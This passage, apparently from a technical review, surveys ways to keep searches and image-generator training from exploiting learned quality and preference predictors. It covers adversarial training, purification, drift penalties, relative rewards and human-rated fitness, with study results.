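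When a predictor rates quality, the right rating for an altered picture is not obvious. Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* that an attack can change a picture's quality as well as its score. Reusing the original's rating therefore teaches the predictor to ignore noise that people may dislike. It is safest to keep the alterations too small to see, but then the predictor learns nothing about larger ones.

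*BiRQA* tested a predictor with and without adversarial training. The predictor had to pick which of two distorted images people had judged closer to an original. Without adversarial training, it was right 79.4% of the time on ordinary images, 40.5% under the one-step attack FGSM and 37.6% under AutoAttack, a stronger method. With adversarial training, the figures were 78.2%, 59.4% and 58.0%. The training therefore lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about one percentage point and recovered roughly half of the accuracy lost to the attacks.

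The training attacks changed each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, so these results provide little evidence about a search that can produce any image. The animal images described earlier are more encouraging, because when researchers searched against recognisers trained to resist attacks, the changes also altered what people saw. If rating predictors behave the same way, a search against an adversarially trained one would be more likely to raise $r$ along with $f$.

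### Purifying the stimulus before scoring it

Purification alters each stimulus before the unchanged predictor scores it, to try to destroy whatever an attacker added. The predicted rating becomes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ might flip the image, shrink and enlarge it, or compress it. DiffPure, a more elaborate method, adds a little random noise and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The attacker's pattern blends into the added noise, so the diffusion model removes both.

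Gushchin and colleagues tested 16 such methods against ten attacks on Linearity, a no-reference quality score that correlates at 0.91 with people's ratings of compressed video. The second column below shows the difference between the purified image's score and the clean image's score, as a share of the clean image's score. The third shows how well the purified images' scores preserved the ranking of the clean images. All figures are averages over clean and attacked images.

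| Method | Remaining error | Rank correlation with clean scores | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 0.077 | 0.728 | 36.7 |
| DiffPure, then sharpening | 0.082 | 0.750 | 2.9 |
| DiffPure | 0.093 | 0.746 | 3.1 |
| Shrink and enlarge | 0.099 | 0.725 | 63.3 |
| Blur | 0.138 | 0.471 | 16.7 |
| Real-ESRGAN (restoration network) | 0.360 | 0.562 | 10.2 |

(The study gives JPEG compression exactly the same figures as shrinking and enlarging, apart from speed, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.)

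The best method reached a correlation of only 0.75 with the original ranking, so a laboratory that purifies every picture loses a good deal of accuracy. Gushchin and colleagues also asked people to compare the purified pictures. People liked the output of DiffPure, Real-ESRGAN and another restoration network, although Real-ESRGAN left far more of the attack's effect on the score than DiffPure did. How much people like a purified picture is therefore a poor guide to whether the attack has been removed.

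These results date from 2024 and, more importantly, the attacks did not account for the purification. Flipping did best by the first measure, but the researchers note that an attacker can easily defeat it by optimising $f(g(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. *Guardians of Image Quality* (2024) describes a stricter benchmark, where some attacks can use the gradients of both the quality score and the defence. In *BiRQA*, DiffPure raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.6% to 45.2%, well short of adversarial training, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 74.1%. It slightly outperformed adversarial training only on SquareAttack, which uses scores without gradients. If those attacks did not account for the purification step, even these gains are overestimates.

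Purification is of little use to a laboratory that runs its own search. Once the purifier $g$ is part of the scoring program, a genetic algorithm maximises $f(g(x))$ because it selects on the final score, so the search is in effect an attack that takes the defence into account. Also, if the search returns a field of speckle, there is no clean original for the purifier to restore.

*Guardians of Image Quality* also covers certified defences, which come with a proof. One kind sorts quality into 12 classes and guarantees that an image's class stays the same for any change up to size $R$, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. This guarantee may cover only very small changes. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, an $R$ of 0.5 allows a typical change of only a third of one step out of 255. The proof also doesn't show that the class is correct, so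 a stimulus in the middle of a badly predicted region can have a wrong rating that is certified as stable.

### Stopping early or staying close to rated stimuli

A laboratory can't tell from the predicted rating when to stop the search, but it can find out by saving the best pattern from each generation and having observers rate them. For the six generations of the contrast example, 20 observers would give 120 ratings. Doing this for 20 separate runs would take 2,400 ratings, which is still modest, and would show whether observers' ratings start to decline at about the same point each time. The result applies only to that predictor and those search settings.

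The laboratory can limit the search without collecting new ratings by rejecting any pattern that is too far from every rated one. If the search may go at most 0.1 beyond the rated contrasts, it ends at $c = 0.6$, where the true rating is 3.4 instead of 1. This also makes the search less likely to discover anything new. The limit depends on a sensible measure of distance, because two ring patterns can be close in pixel values and still differ in the speckle that inflates the score.

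### Searching within a generator's range

An image generator offers a looser limit, because most of what it can produce looks more or less like a picture. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents*, used one to improve damaged photographs. They searched for the generator's input noise $z$ that minimises

$$D\big(h(z), x_0\big) - \lambda f\big(h(z)\big)$$

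where $h$ turns noise into an image in 20 steps, $x_0$ is the original photograph, $f$ is a no-reference quality score, and $D$ compares the two images after shrinking them by a factor of 32. A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 16 by 16, so $D$ preserves the layout and overall colour but leaves fine detail free to change.

The researchers illustrate the alternatives with a quality score called LIQE. Searching over pixels produced either invisible changes or visible faults, as in the attacks described earlier. Only searching over the generator's noise made the picture look better, and removing $D$ from that search shifted the colours.

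To compare eight quality scores, they then enhanced the same photographs using each score as a guide. Twenty-five observers each made 560 forced choices between the results. In the table, a difference of one unit means observers preferred the better result 75% of the time.

| Quality score | Rank correlation with ratings | Enhancement score from observers |
|---|---|---|
| LIQE | 0.881 | 1.22 |
| CLIPIQA+ | 0.855 | −0.81 |
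| MUSIQ | 0.853 | 1.09 |
| UNIQUE | 0.838 | 0.87 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.827 | −0.89 |
| DBCNN | 0.789 | 0.29 |
| HyperIQA | 0.776 | 0.43 |
| NIQE | 0.706 | −2.22 |

CLIPIQA+ had the second-highest correlation but ranked sixth as a guide for enhancement. By these scores, observers would prefer LIQE's result to CLIPIQA+'s about 91% of the time. HyperIQA ranked seventh by correlation but fourth as a guide. A laboratory that plans to search against a predictor should therefore compare candidates by the stimuli the search produces as well as by their fit to test data. The CLIPIQA+ result is not an example of exploitation, though, because the enhancement it guided failed by changing photographs too little.

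This comparison doesn't show that any of the enhanced photographs were better than the originals. In a later test, Zhang and colleagues applied their method, with an improved version of LIQE, to images that other programs had already enhanced. In four tasks, observers preferred the new version to the starting image 77% to 88% of the time. Each task used only ten image pairs, which the researchers selected partly because the two versions looked clearly different. Still, the result is direct evidence that searching for higher predicted quality can improve pictures for people.

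The method can introduce its own artifacts. With MUSIQ, it produced unnatural fine hairs along an animal's tail. When the researchers removed an extra network that ties the generator to the original photograph, the generator added smooth, cartoon-like content. The search is also slow because each of up to 40 steps requires computing a gradient through the whole generation process.

### Penalising drift from the base generator

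Training an image generator on a predicted rating changes what the generator can produce, so its original range is no longer a limit. Many developers therefore add a penalty for drift. If $p_0$ is the distribution of images from the untuned generator and $p$ that of the tuned one, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(x)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

where KL is the measure of drift introduced earlier. The distribution that maximises this expression is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$. An image that the untuned generator never produces therefore stays impossible, but a rare one can become common if its score is high enough.

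Suppose again that one in 1,000 images has garish colour, and that the predictor gives these images a score 0.2 higher than the score it gives all the others. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of garish colour by $e^2$, and the share of garish images rises to 0.7%. With $\beta = 0.02$, it multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, and the share rises to 96%. A large $\beta$ is safe partly because it keeps the generator from changing much.

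*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that the penalty mostly slows training. When runs with and without it reached similar predicted ratings, the images had similar faults. The penalty still gives developers more time to notice a problem, but training takes longer.

### Combining rewards

Liang and colleagues also trained generators on several rewards at once. One was GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right arrangement. Training on GenEval alone produced the right objects with simplified or missing backgrounds. Adding the preference score HPS restored richer scenes, because an empty background lowers HPS.

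The generator gains less on each reward when the rewards compete. After 300 updates, the newer of the two generators scored 0.976 on GenEval when trained on GenEval alone, and 0.924 when trained on GenEval, HPS and CLIP together. Its HPS score was 0.364 after separate training and 0.313 after joint training. Liang and colleagues support the claim about exploitation with example images, and they say that combining rewards delays the problem but does not remove it. The shortcuts return if training runs long enough, so they still recommend stopping early.

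Combining rewards works only if they have different faults. If two rewards favour strong colour, their sum will too. Even when the faults are opposite, optimising the sum may only produce a compromise between them.

### Limits for each prompt

Ba and colleagues argue that using a single target for all prompts causes exploitation. Some prompts allow higher scores than others. Early in training, a picture of a plain cup might reach the highest score possible without exploiting the predictor. After that, its score can rise only through exploitation. The usual loss subtracts the predicted rating from a constant. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so the loss pushes every image's predicted rating up, however good the image already is.

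Their method estimates a limit for each prompt:

1. Generate 50 images with the untuned generator and score each with several predictors.
2. Keep the images that no other image beats, meaning that no other scores at least as high on every predictor and higher on one.
3. Train the generator to move its scores towards those of the images that remain.

The targets are then scores that the generator has already reached for that prompt. GPT-4o also checks samples during training for early signs of collapse. In a test on 200 samples, it agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time. When it detects these signs, the program drops the predictor responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. The targets for the remaining predictors may then rise as training produces better images. The preparation takes two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each update takes 3% longer.

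Ten annotators compared the results on prompts from a public collection. They preferred the new method to the untuned generator 76% of the time, to weighted combinations of rewards 80% of the time, and to training on the single predictor HP 61% of the time. The researchers mention 300 prompts, but every percentage they report corresponds to a whole number out of 93, so there may have been only 93 comparisons with each alternative. In that case, the interval around the 61% would be 51% to 71%.

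Observers therefore preferred the whole package, but nobody knows how much of this is due to the limits for each prompt, because the only tests that removed the parts one at a time used automatic scores. Any error in the scores of the first 50 images also carries over into the limit. If the highest-scoring image is garish, the method will train the generator towards that image's score.

### Relative rewards

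Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, cancel a predictor's biases by subtraction. They score each image twice, once with a desirable phrase such as "Realistic photo" added to the prompt and once with an undesirable one such as "CG Render". The reward is the difference:

$$f_{\text{rel}}(x) = z(x)\cdot t_{+} - z(x)\cdot t_{-} = z(x)\cdot(t_{+} - t_{-})$$

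Here $z(x)$ is the image's embedding, and $t_+$ and $t_-$ are the embeddings of the two prompts. The researchers report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with reddish tones, PickScore to images with purple tones, and ImageReward to images with overexposed areas. If a red tint adds 0.02 to both scores, the difference stays the same, so the generator isn't rewarded for tinting its images. For a predictor that takes no text, such as an aesthetic score, they subtract the score of a slightly noisier copy of the image.

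Ten trained annotators and three experts evaluated images from 500 prompts, and five annotators judged each. All the trained versions below used HPS as their predictor.

| Training of the generator FLUX | HPS | Realism rated "excellent" | Overall rated "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align, ordinary reward | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
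| Direct-Align, relative reward | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

Compared with the untuned generator, the three methods that raised HPS produced fewer excellent images, while the relative reward left HPS unchanged and produced over five times as many. Direct-Align is the researchers' own training procedure, and the last two rows differ mainly in the reward, so the improvement is largely due to the subtraction. Of the generator methods described here, this one has the clearest confirmation by observers. Part of the gain may come from requesting realism, which was one of the qualities the annotators judged.

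The method depends on how well the predictor has learned the phrases. "Cyberpunk" is rare in HPS's training data, and training the generator towards it produced grid-like artefacts and little improvement in people's ratings. The subtraction also doesn't remove errors that affect the two scores differently. If the predictor associates film grain with real photographs, adding grain can still increase the generator's reward. Shen and colleagues saw no exploitation in their runs.

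### People as the fitness function

The surest protection is to use human ratings as the fitness, because then there is no predictor to exploit. The number of ratings required limits this approach. The sep-CMA-ES runs scored 2,000 images for each prompt, which would require 30,000 ratings with 15 observers per image.

Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2024), in *Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience*, used far fewer. They evolved frightening images with 20 participants, who rated their fear on a ten-point scale. Each run had ten generations of eight images, or 80 images in total. In one condition, the fitness was the participant's rating. In another, it was the response of the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal. In a control condition, it was random.

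In the last three generations, the images evolved on ratings scored 1.67 points higher for fear than the control images, while those evolved on skin conductance differed from the controls by only 0.05 points. Most of the images evolved on skin conductance showed insects, as the frightening ones did, but they lacked the qualities that made those images frightening. Skin conductance is a measurement rather than a learned predictor, but it failed as a proxy in the same way a learned predictor can.

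Such a small budget is enough only if the search space is small. When Valevicius and colleagues evolved all 768 numbers in an image embedding, the images did not converge on any category. They restricted the search to the 80 directions in which pictures of animals vary most, and the images then converged within about six generations.

Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, compared a predictor with people by evolving the 100-number codes of an art generator in two runs that started from the same 15 images. One run used scores from NIMA, a network trained on ratings of photographs, as the fitness, and the other used the average rating from five people. The run with people took 1,875 ratings over 25 generations, or 375 per person.

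Fitness rose in both runs. The researchers tested whether people found the results more attractive than random images, and concluded that human guidance was crucial. They had also used NIMA to improve individual images during mutation, by trying 100 small changes and keeping those that raised the score. Participants saw no more benefit from this than from random changes. NIMA was trained on photographs but used to score art, which may explain much of the failure. The study had only one small group of raters, so its evidence is only suggestive.

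People's ratings are noisy, so this kind of search still suffers from the optimiser's curse. If 15 images are equally good and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, the highest average from five raters will be about 0.85 points too high. New observers should rate the winners before anyone reports how good they are. Raters also tire, and the search may fit the tastes of five people rather than the public's.

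Combining a predictor with human observers reduces the number of ratings needed. The predictor could score 2,000 images over ten stages. At each stage, 15 observers would rate the ten images it scored highest and choose the parents of the next stage. This takes 1,500 ratings, compared with 30,000 if the observers rated every image. But if all ten are exploiting stimuli, the observers have nothing good to choose, so the laboratory should mix in a few images picked at random.

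### Choosing among the measures

1. Establish who runs the search. If outsiders can optimise against a published score, use adversarial training, test it with attacks that know every part of the defence, and have observers check the leading entries.
2. For a search of your own, multiply the number of stimuli by the number of observers each one needs. If you can afford that many judgements, let people supply the fitness.
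3. Otherwise, keep the search within the rated range or the range of a generator, and save its best stimuli at regular intervals. When training a generator, try a relative reward first if the predictor takes text and knows the words you need.
4. Have new observers rate the saved stimuli from several runs. Use the last ones before the ratings fall.
5. If those are not good enough, add all the new ratings to the training data, retrain and return to step 3. Where several predictors disagreed about the failures, penalise disagreement in the next search. Where they all gave high scores, change the architecture or the input instead.
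6. Stop when a new round no longer improves observers' ratings by more than their margin of error.
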